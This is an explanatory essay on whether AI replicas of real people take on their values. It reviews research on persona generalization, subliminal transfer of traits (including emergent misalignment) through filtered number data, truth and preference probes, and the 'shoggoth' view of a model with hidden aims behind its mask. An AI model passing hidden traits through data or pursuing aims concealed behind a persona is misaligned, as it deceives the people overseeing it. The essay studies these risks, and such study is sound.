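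### How far a character spreads

Even if a model infers the right character, it may express that character only on the topics it was trained on. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a paper from November 2026, found a regular pattern in how such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did the same in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If *p*_in is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and *p*_out is the rate in another domain, then approximately:

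$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Suppose α is −0.5 and the slope β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate rises to about 54%.

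For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, models of different sizes and designs fell close to a single line (*R*² of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Predictions for models left out when fitting the line were less accurate, with a median *R*² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so these settings cannot stop a behaviour from spreading without also weakening it in the domain where the engineer wants it.

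The choice of layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less for a given rate in the training domain than when they trained only the first three, at least once the model had learned the behaviour well. In the example above, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the repair rate from 76% to 54% for a model whose medical rate was 97.7%. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

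An engineer who wanted Ruth's style without a character guessed by the model might therefore try training only the later layers, though nobody has tested this on a replica. A model can give unsafe advice or flatter in almost any conversation, but Ruth's attitude to independence matters in only a few. The law also describes how much a behaviour spreads, not whether the source person would behave that way in the new domain.

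The system prompt used in training (standing instructions placed before the conversation) also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two models four behaviours, including inserting the word "goblin" into their answers, under 15 different system prompts. When a prompt produced internal activity close to that of the default Assistant, the behaviour tended to appear under other prompts too. The more the activity differed, the more the behaviour tended to be limited to the training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

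This suggests that training on Ruth's replies under a generic prompt about a helpful assistant would change the model's behaviour widely. A distinctive prompt about Ruth would be more likely to confine her character to conversations that use that prompt. A company might want this if the same model also does other work, but someone who later rewrote the prompt could lose part of the character without noticing.

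### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is stranger than these experiments, in which a person could at least guess which character the training data suggested. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

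More serious traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with emergent misalignment, after removing numbers with unpleasant associations such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt without fine-tuning did not pass on animal preferences, so a replica made only by prompting is probably unlikely to pick up traits this way.

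Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights change by a small amount δ as it comes to prefer owls. For some input, let *J* describe how the output responds to a change in each weight. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then a positive multiple of:

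$$\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. Except in special cases, it moves at least partly in the same direction. This holds for any input, including a request for more numbers. The result depends on the two models having the same starting weights, because otherwise the same change δ could have very different effects in each. In Cloud and colleagues' tests across different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other.

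Researchers disagree about which conditions subliminal learning needs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found the strongest effect at middling ranks and none when they retrained all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

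Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, but chose the best learning rate separately for each rank. The peak at middling ranks disappeared, and the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on the same 25,800 examples from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable.

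LoRA is one of several ways to get this result. Penalising large weight changes and using more distinct examples also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suspect that all these measures favour simple solutions, and that a general love of cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

Evidence from a much smaller model also counts against the claim that LoRA is essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect after retraining all the weights. They also found much weaker transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data or architecture. Among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different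 starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but without one it may be too weak to be much of a concern.

### Whether a person could pass traits on this way

Ruth shares no weights with any language model, so the theorem gives no reason to think that her delivery schedules contain a hidden copy of her values. Her words can still reveal a good deal about her, since people who write in similar ways tend to share attitudes. But a model that uses this pattern is inferring a character in the ordinary way, as an attentive reader might.

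People may also reveal their values through what they select. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method by Aden-Ali and others that starts with existing pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. A model scores each pair by how much a prompt describing some trait, such as a tendency to flatter, increases its preference for the better answer. Training a student model on only the highest-scoring pairs can give it the trait, even if it is a different model from the one that scored them. The trait came from the selection, so no model with the trait had to write any of the text.

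Ruth also selects when she chooses which emails to answer or which of two drafts to send. Thousands of these choices might contain enough evidence of her traits for a model to learn from. But the scoring method is designed to pick out pairs that favour one trait, while Ruth's choices also depend on her mood, the time of day and what the other person asked.

A small study came closer to testing human sources directly. The researchers collected ratings of chatbot answers from people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations on neutral subjects. They trained a separate model on about 600 preferences from each country, gave each model opinion surveys, and compared its answers with those of the public in all four countries. No model was reliably closer to its own country than to the others. This is weak evidence, since the models had only half a billion parameters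 and a country's average opinion is a crude target. Still, nobody has yet shown that a person's values reach a model through text or ratings unrelated to those values.

### Machine-written text in a person's voice

Many people leave too short a record to fine-tune a replica on, and an obvious remedy is to have a model write more text in their voice. Some of the training text then comes from a model, which makes the results on subliminal learning more relevant.

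In August 2026, researchers tested what happens when one model imitates another and a third is trained on the imitation. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as teachers. Each answered 1,000 requests while imitating one of the other two. The prompt either named the model to imitate or gave three anonymous examples of its answers. The researchers fine-tuned three student models on these answers, then looked at how the students wrote and which company's model they claimed to be.

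The students' writing moved towards the model that the teacher had been imitating. The shift was about 11 percentage points, as measured by a classifier trained to tell the three teachers apart, compared with 14 for the teachers' own imitations. But the students' claims about who they were moved only 0.3 points towards the imitated model on average. They named the teacher's model family 17.7 points more often than students trained on answers by people did. For example, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude would tend to write more like Claude without becoming much more likely to call itself Claude.

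Suppose an engineer has 200 of Ruth's emails and asks Claude to write 10,000 more like them. A replica trained on the new emails could learn her lower-case style and still acquire traits from Claude. Her friends might well think the extra emails had improved the replica, because they would judge it mainly by its style. Claude would also have had to guess what Ruth would say in each new email, so the replica would learn those guesses and no new information about her.

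The experiment measured what the students called themselves, not their values, and a model's claims about its identity do not reliably predict its behaviour. Training on human answers also made all three students less likely to claim their own original identity, which complicates the comparison with human text. In a partial exception, one student, DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted its claims towards Claude when Gemini imitated Claude. The result shows that style and at least one other trait can come from different sources, but it doesn't establish that goals would follow the producer.

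Engineers may be able to check such data before using it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a dataset most probable. When they tried this on numbers generated by teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named that animal. The same search on Claude's version of Ruth's emails might produce a description of the character those emails suggest. Ruth could then read it and object. The method would work less well on her own emails, because the theory behind it assumes that a prompted model generated the data.

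### A type of person

A trait can become less specific when it passes from one model to another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether students picked up traits other than their teacher's. For instance, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases involving colours, animals and cities, at least one other trait increased more than the teacher's own. In 56.4%, at least one of those traits was closely related to the teacher's, such as a similar colour. Each teacher and student came from the same model, which favours transfer.

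Colours are very different from goals, but the same thing could happen when a model infers a person's values. Many people have written about running charities, so the model has plenty of material for imitating a typical food bank director, but far less for imitating one who would turn down an offer to feed twice as many people. Peng and colleagues found stereotyping in digital twins, as we would expect if models fill gaps this way.

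A typical character is often a good guess, since most people resemble others of their type in most respects. It should work well for routine questions, and it could make a replica look as if it had learned the person's values. For someone famous, the model may fill in the actual person, though probably as the public sees them. A replica of Allaire might draw on years of press coverage as well as the material he gave it, so it might behave more as he does in interviews than as he does in private meetings.

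Ruth's replica can only fill the gaps in her character with what is typical of charity directors, so it may miss how she differs from them, such as how much she would sacrifice to keep her charity independent.

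## Whether a replica's values are represented inside the model or only performed

Suppose the model has inferred Ruth's character correctly, and her replica turns down the county's offer, writing that the charity has to stay independent. Something inside the model may influence its decisions the way the wish for independence influences Ruth's. Or the model may only be producing the sentence she would have written, without anything inside it that would affect other decisions. The difference matters to anyone who gives the replica an email account, because a value that is only performed might disappear as soon as somebody argues with it.

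Two experiments from 2026 used probes to look inside models while they played characters. One tested whether the models came to treat a character's beliefs as true, and the other tested what the models preferred to do.

### How a probe works

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or piece of a word. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements that they already know to be true or false and record the activations at the end of each one. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following score is high for true statements and low for false ones:

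$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the list of activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a new statement lies. To compare different versions of a model, researchers can rescale the score so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1:

$$\text{truth reading} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

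If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a statement that scores −1 has a truth reading of 0.25. If fine-tuning raises its score to −0.8, the reading rises to 0.30.

A high probe reading may reflect a statement's plausibility rather than whether the model treats it as true, because true statements tend to be more plausible than false ones. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction, so a probe that worked on the original model may be inaccurate on the new version unless researchers retrain it. The model may not use the information that the probe detects, so researchers also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations and check whether its behaviour changes.

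### Playing Darwin

Charles Darwin would probably have agreed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. A model playing him will say so too, although its training text often explains why physicists abandoned the idea. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, tests whether playing someone with such a false belief changes what the model represents as true.

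The study used 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The trained model's readings should rise for both sets if training merely made it more gullible, but mainly for the first set if it took on the person's beliefs.

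For ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers per persona. They used the same questions for every persona, such as whether people can truly change. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers in character, so Llama learned the Darwin persona from Claude's imitation of him, not from anything Darwin wrote.

Character training starts from a constitution, which here is a short description of the character's voice and worldview. A teacher model answers questions with the constitution in its prompt. The student model learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on text in which the character describes itself. For comparison, the researchers tested a model with emergent misalignment, a broad change in character that can follow narrow training on harmful answers.

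To test behaviour, they made each model assert a false belief and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. These are the results for Llama 70B:

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Beliefs defended | Later answers that fit the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
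| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The misaligned model was tested on different false statements, and its rise of 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The figure for character training measures how much further the person's beliefs moved than matched statements the person would have rejected. It was 0.20 at a deeper layer, where the probe also worked better on text in chat format.

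After ordinary fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the right person 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew that person's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as Darwin. 65% of the time, it defended true statements that the person would have accepted, so it wasn't just giving way to any objection. Prompting also changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. That result is more relevant to a bot like Allaire's.

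The model did contain good information about what each person would believe. A second probe could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, the beliefs they would have accepted from those they would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model could predict someone's answer without representing it as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning points the model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its view of the world. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, since models trained to play characters by the same method, on 4,000 or 7,000 examples, still changed less than the misaligned models. But Ruth is not a character the model already contains. When the researchers put 32 biographical facts in the prompt without naming the person, the model took on some famous identities 80%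 to 100% of the time but never took on some obscure ones. Fine-tuning on a stranger's emails might therefore have to build more of the character from scratch, and it isn't clear whether that would make the result deeper or shallower.

Character training looks like the better method for an engineer who wants a replica to keep Ruth's values when someone argues against them. But somebody has to write her constitution first, and her emails don't show which goal should rank highest, so the method could give the replica a firm goal that isn't Ruth's.

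All these results concern beliefs, which are an imperfect guide to goals. The model had strong evidence against the aether before anyone asked it to play Darwin, whereas Ruth's wish for independence contradicts no fact about the world. A replica might therefore adopt her wish more easily than Victorian physics, but it might also abandon the wish more easily, because no evidence supports it.

### A shared direction for preferences

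In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to motivation by repeatedly showing a model two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and having it choose one to complete. The pool included maths problems, requests for stories and requests for help with crimes.

From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. In the standard version of this approach, the chance of choosing task *A* over task *B* is:

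$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function Φ, the inverse of the probit function, turns the gap in utility into a probability, and σ measures how much choices between the two tasks vary. If μ for a maths problem is one σ higher than μ for a phishing email, the model should choose the maths problem 84% of the time. A program finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Because each task appears in several pairs, the fit puts tasks on a common scale even if the model never compared them directly.

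The researchers then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations as it finished reading a task. They gave the model no persona for this, so the choices were those of the default Assistant. On new tasks, predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

On Gemma, the direction also controlled which of two tasks the model chose. The researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. The model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on which task got the addition and which the subtraction. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering did not work this way on Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from a single model.

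They next prompted Gemma to adopt six personas, among them a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The probe trained on the Assistant predicted the preferences of all six. This proves little for a persona that resembles the Assistant, since a probe that only ever predicted the Assistant's preferences would do fairly well. Kross is a better test because his utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had predicted only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a slightly negative correlation with Kross's utilities, but the correlation was +0.24.

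The model therefore seems to represent a task's attractiveness in partly the same way for the Assistant and for Kross, although they are attracted to different things. The overlap is only partial, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Another test gave clearer results. The probe scored harmless answers 4.52 points above harmful ones when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 points below them when it was Kross. A comparison probe, built on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, scored harmless answers higher in both cases. On Qwen, the first probe's gap shrank under the Kross prompt but did not reverse.

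Gilg and colleagues could steer Kross into choosing a helpful task over a harmful one by adding the direction to the helpful task's words, even though he was prompted to do the opposite. This suggests that the direction does not measure obedience to the persona prompt.

One of their tests resembles the setup of a prompted replica. They wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence, for example from a fascination with TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. In comparisons of the two versions on Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases. A line in Allaire's notes about how much he values a regulator's trust could similarly change how the model represents a deal, as well as how it talks about one. However, an interest in TED talks is much simpler than a trade-off between trust and growth.

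The results for fine-tuned characters are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model's choices predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own utilities did. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, probes barely transferred between it and the Assistant. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the Assistant's. A company therefore could not assume that a probe developed on the Assistant would track a fine-tuned replica's preferences.

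Even a perfect probe for utilities might not show whether a replica of Martin, the financial adviser, acted out of honesty or only out of fear of gossip, because motives that lead to the same choices give the same utilities.

### A role played by something with other aims

In Yudkowsky's example, an actress plays a man without sharing his motives, and she has motives of her own. Some people suspect that the same is true of language models and the characters they play. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic say the extreme version of this view is popular, though they do not endorse it. In that version, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals.

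In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) find a milder version implicit in work by Smith and colleagues on detecting deception. Smith and colleagues distinguish a model that knowingly writes fiction from one that intends to deceive, which assumes that the model has intentions apart from those of its characters. If that is right, Ruth's replica may be pursuing one of the model's own aims, such as following instructions, and would stop acting like Ruth when that aim required it.

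In the Darwin experiment, the model continued to represent the aether as false whatever it said in character. This shows that its knowledge persisted, but it doesn't support this position, which is about aims rather than knowledge.

Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that persist across personas and found no clear sign of them. They applied a probe trained on one persona to another and checked which persona its predictions resembled. The predictions were closer to the persona the probe was trained on, with an average correlation of 0.67, than to the Assistant, with 0.38. If an Assistant-like agent lay behind every persona, they should have leaned towards the Assistant. After the researchers removed the influence of both personas in each test, what remained resembled the Assistant no more than several other personas, and the mathematician most of all.

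This is the best reply to the shoggoth view, but the test would have missed an agent that cared about something other than tasks like these, or one that acted only in rare circumstances.

Marks and colleagues report some evidence on each side. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a model without post-training would. A system with its own goals might have done something more purposeful. In another test, the model continued a passage in which a person flips a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails for planning to poison a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the person was speaking, not the Assistant. The version without post-training was typically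 close to even.

Preferences from post-training can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that an agent is playing the roles, or that post-training changed the model's predictions more widely than its developers intended, which wouldn't require an agent. In either case, the Assistant's preferences might also affect a replica's decisions.

### Role-play with no player

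Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. It does not settle on one character in advance. At any moment the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. Unlike a human performer, the model has no aims of its own behind the part, so it is "role play all the way down". (Berger and Dung note that Shanahan has since suggested a softer reading, on which this is mainly a useful way of talking.)

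*Fictionalism about Personas* defends the related view that personas are fictional characters the model generates. It argues that anyone who thinks a persona's mental states are real needs to explain how training could have produced them, and that no one holding this view can do so.

On either view, nothing in Ruth's replica wants independence, just as no one in a printed novel wants anything. Berger and Dung argue that if everything in a model that might count as a belief or desire changes with the character, the model probably has no beliefs or desires itself and only simulates characters that have them. The Kross result fits this well, because the preference direction changes with the character. The evidence on beliefs is less favourable. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model's representation of truth stayed mostly the same under ordinary role-play, although Berger and Dung cite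 another study in which it depended on the role.

The strongest objection to the view that a replica's values are only performed is that its role includes its decisions. An actor who plays a thief steals nothing, but a replica that plays a generous donor and has access to a bank account gives away real money. In Gemma, changing the internal state that represents a task as attractive also changed which task the model chose, and influencing choices is a large part of what a desire does in a person. Shanahan and colleagues accept the practical point, since they warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat.

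Berger and Dung think the distinction still has consequences. A model that only simulates characters should switch between them more readily and so pursue any one goal less consistently. They also expect it to pursue goals in less extreme ways, because its behaviour would depend on what such characters typically do in the training text, where few people sacrifice everything to a single aim. If Ruth's replica only simulates her, it is less likely to use alarming means to keep the charity independent, but also less likely to keep defending that independence through a whole year of negotiations.

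### Preferences as real as any the model has

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these states are fully mental. Berger and Dung explain that a system has a quasi-desire if attributing the desire to it helps explain and predict its behavior. Chalmers has also said that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", meaning that the Assistant's states belong to the system itself.

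The argument depends on how consistently a system stays in character. If it never drops the character, saying that it is pretending adds no predictions to saying that it has the character's desires. By this standard, the Darwin replica that abandons the aether at the first objection 86% of the time is playing a role, at least where Darwin's mistaken beliefs are concerned. The character-trained version defends such beliefs 62% of the time, so it is harder to dismiss as role-play. A replica might therefore have some of its source person's preferences in this sense and only act out others.

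Jack Lindsey of Anthropic challenged Chalmers with a case close to a personal replica. A model can write John F. Kennedy's side of a conversation and say it was born in 1917, yet it seems odd to conclude that the model realises Kennedy. Lindsey asked why the Assistant should be any different. Chalmers's claim was about the Assistant, so it does not automatically extend to a replica of a person. Gilg and colleagues' results on Gemma make it harder to distinguish the two cases, because the Assistant and the prompted personas partly share a way of representing their preferences.

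*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that what the model encounters fits the Assistant's picture of itself but not Kennedy's. The Assistant expects users and computer tools, and finds them. Kennedy would expect to phone his wife or sign a cheque, and would be puzzled to know every common programming language. The post predicts that a model trained on many coding tasks while told that it was Kennedy would not end up modelling itself as a president living in the sixties.

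Ruth's replica falls somewhere in between. While it works by email, suppliers answer and vans arrive much as they do for her. It can't act as Ruth when someone asks it to go and check the freezer. This objection applies more to the replica's beliefs about itself than to its values, because an AI that knows it isn't Ruth could still want her charity to stay independent.

### The missing experiment

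Neither experiment fine-tuned a model on a real person's words and then compared its internal preferences with that person's. To do this for Ruth, researchers would first have her make several hundred choices between two options, such as a new fridge or a year without a difficult sponsor. They would estimate her utilities as Gilg and colleagues did for models, and keep her answers out of the training data. They would then fine-tune a model on her emails, give the replica the same choices, and train a probe on its activations.

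The useful pairs are the ones where Ruth disagrees with both the Assistant and other food bank directors. If the probe's readings match her choices on these pairs, and steering along the probe's direction changes what the replica chooses, the model has something that works like her preferences. The researchers would also need two comparison models, one fine-tuned on another director's emails and one on emails Claude wrote in imitation of Ruth. If all three models gave similar readings, the training would have produced a typical director who writes like Ruth.

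Berger and Dung's work suggests varying the stakes and the description of the character separately as a further check. The researchers could change how many more people the county would feed, then how independent the prompt makes Ruth sound. If the replica's answer changed with the prompt's wording but hardly changed with the number of people fed, it would look more like a performance. Ruth would have to answer the same versions of the offer, since she may care less about the number than her colleagues assume.

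## What the underlying model and later reinforcement learning add

Even if training on Ruth's emails worked well, her replica could get motivations from two sources unrelated to her. The underlying model has values before an engineer trains it on her emails, and these may shape the replica's answers to questions the emails don't cover. The engineer may then add reinforcement learning to make the replica more useful, which can shift its character towards whatever earns reward.

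### How the Assistant gets its values

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is well suited to studying where a model's values come from, because its developers publish the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a test of these copies on 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. Another model scored how far each answer favoured one value over the other. The researchers then ranked the values by their wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players.

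After pretraining alone, the model complied with harmful requests, and values related to safety ranked low. These values rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, some chosen for safety. They fell again during preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, and the finished model gave safety little priority. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The researchers suspect this is because it rewarded only tasks with checkable answers.

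The developers had curated the preference data and probably did not intend this result, so an Assistant's values may differ from the ones its developers meant to teach. The 265 values are also not fully independent, because in many models the ranking depends heavily on how readily the model refuses requests. Claude models rank the values associated with refusal high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rank them low. Two replicas of Ruth built on different models might therefore differ in what they refuse to do, regardless of what her emails contain.

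In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular sets of example answers and had GPT-4o classify the models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion as support, neutral or oppose. With one set, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. That set contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, so the Llama model probably picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5. With the other set, the same model became more supportive of immigration.

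Standard preference optimisation then changed these stances little, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually expressed similar values. It had more effect when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values. This may be why preference optimisation mattered more for Olmo, though the two tests also measured different things.

Fine-tuning on a person's messages is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so it should be able to change the opinions a replica expresses, but only to the extent that the messages bear on those opinions. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned replica wouldn't choose between big and small cities, which probably reflected the underlying model's neutrality.

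### Correcting a preference the model already has

An engineer might try to train the Assistant's opinions away. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They trained three models on sets of answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

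The models exaggerated the mix of groups in their training answers. If 70% of those answers came from one group, a model's answers matched that group's on more than 70% of the questions where they matched either group's. On questions not covered in training, its answers shifted in the same direction, but by less. Having the models reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration.

A replica of someone who is torn could exaggerate their stronger preference. Suppose Ruth's emails favour keeping control of the food bank 70% of the time and sharing it 30% of the time. Her replica might favour control almost always, making her seem more single-minded than she is.

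Liu and colleagues then tried to remove political preferences that a model had already learned. More supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers worked regardless of the starting preference. Preference optimisation on the same set left most of the preference in place, and removing a strong preference required a set with a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of answers. An engineer who wants Ruth's opinions to replace the Assistant's would therefore probably get better results from training on more of her own answers than from using rewards.

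A preference that replaces an earlier one may also be easier to change. Liu and colleagues tried to change the models' answers with five interventions, some applied during use and others to the weights. Models that had sided with Republicans from the first stage of training changed between 0% and 25% of their answers on average, depending on the intervention. Models that had been neutral throughout changed between 7% and 58%. Models whose first preference had been reversed in a later stage also tended to change more. A replica of someone who disagrees with the Assistant is in a similar position, so it might lose that person's opinions more easily than a replica of someone who agrees.

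### Values that never appear

The underlying model's values have more chance to show in a prompted replica. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, September 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated societies of agents. It used about 1,200 personas built from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a persona's demographic facts, a way of arguing, and a high, medium or low position on each of two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

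Each persona then had about six conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age, and kept a summary of each one in memory. A separate model judged which values the personas expressed. Under the strict rule, a persona with traditional values had to express clearly traditional ones. The lenient rule also accepted a balanced position.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
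|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the assigned values at the start, strict rule | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Expressed the assigned values at the start, lenient rule | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Changed values in later conversations, strict rule | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Changed values in later conversations, lenient rule | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

More than half the personas failed the strict test in their first two conversations, but very few changed afterwards. This stability isn't evidence that a replica is faithful to the person, because a persona that starts with the wrong values and keeps them also counts as stable. An engineer who only checked whether Ruth's replica still gave the same answers after a month could miss the failure.

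In a test of only 82 personas, removing the demographic facts and leaving only the assigned values raised strict faithfulness to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only 39% for Gemma. The facts had apparently made the models less likely to follow the assigned values. If a prompt describes an elderly farmer with unusual values, the model may write a typical elderly farmer instead.

The strongest predictor of failure was an instruction to be persuasive, which multiplied the odds of failure by 3.3 to 5.0. Atif and colleagues conjecture that this instruction brings out general habits of argument from the model's training, which compete with the persona's values. If so, Ruth's replica might express her values less faithfully when told to win over a donor than when asked for her opinion.

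The most common change was for personas with traditional values to move from a balanced position on the other scale to an emphasis on survival. Profiles combining traditional values with an emphasis on survival grew from 10.3% of those assigned to between 18.4% and 39.2% of the final ones. This differs from the simple shift toward liberal values that earlier work on language models might suggest. Part of the change may come from the topics discussed, since almost anyone discussing unemployment benefits will talk about economic security. The judge's percentages are also approximate, as Atif and colleagues acknowledge. A position on two scales is very little information about someone, so a replica with hours of interviews in its prompt might well do better.

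### Kinder than the source person

Developers train the Assistant to be helpful and harmless, but many people are sometimes unhelpful or harmful. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few lines of conversation, as if cured. They blame training that pushes models towards an overly cheerful persona. Similarly, a teacher could easily talk simulated students into a different learning style.

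*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at playing villains and morally ambiguous characters. Further training could reverse this effect, but *HumanLLM* (2026) warns that a model which convincingly expresses antagonism and bias may also produce harmful or manipulative text. *HumanLLM* recommends adding safety training before anyone uses such a model outside research, though this might make its portrayals less realistic again.

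The Assistant also has its own way of saying no. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that people usually soften a refusal to spare the other person's feelings, while models tend to give a moral justification, and that recent frontier models apologise less than older ones. Suppose Ruth turns down a sponsor with "sorry, can't do logos". If her replica falls back on the model's way of refusing, it might explain why the sponsor was wrong to ask. The sponsor would then think Ruth disapproved of the request, when she just had a rule about parcels.

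These studies examined assistants and invented characters, and none tested whether a replica of a real person withholds that person's unpopular opinions. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were more trusting and more rational than the people they imitated.

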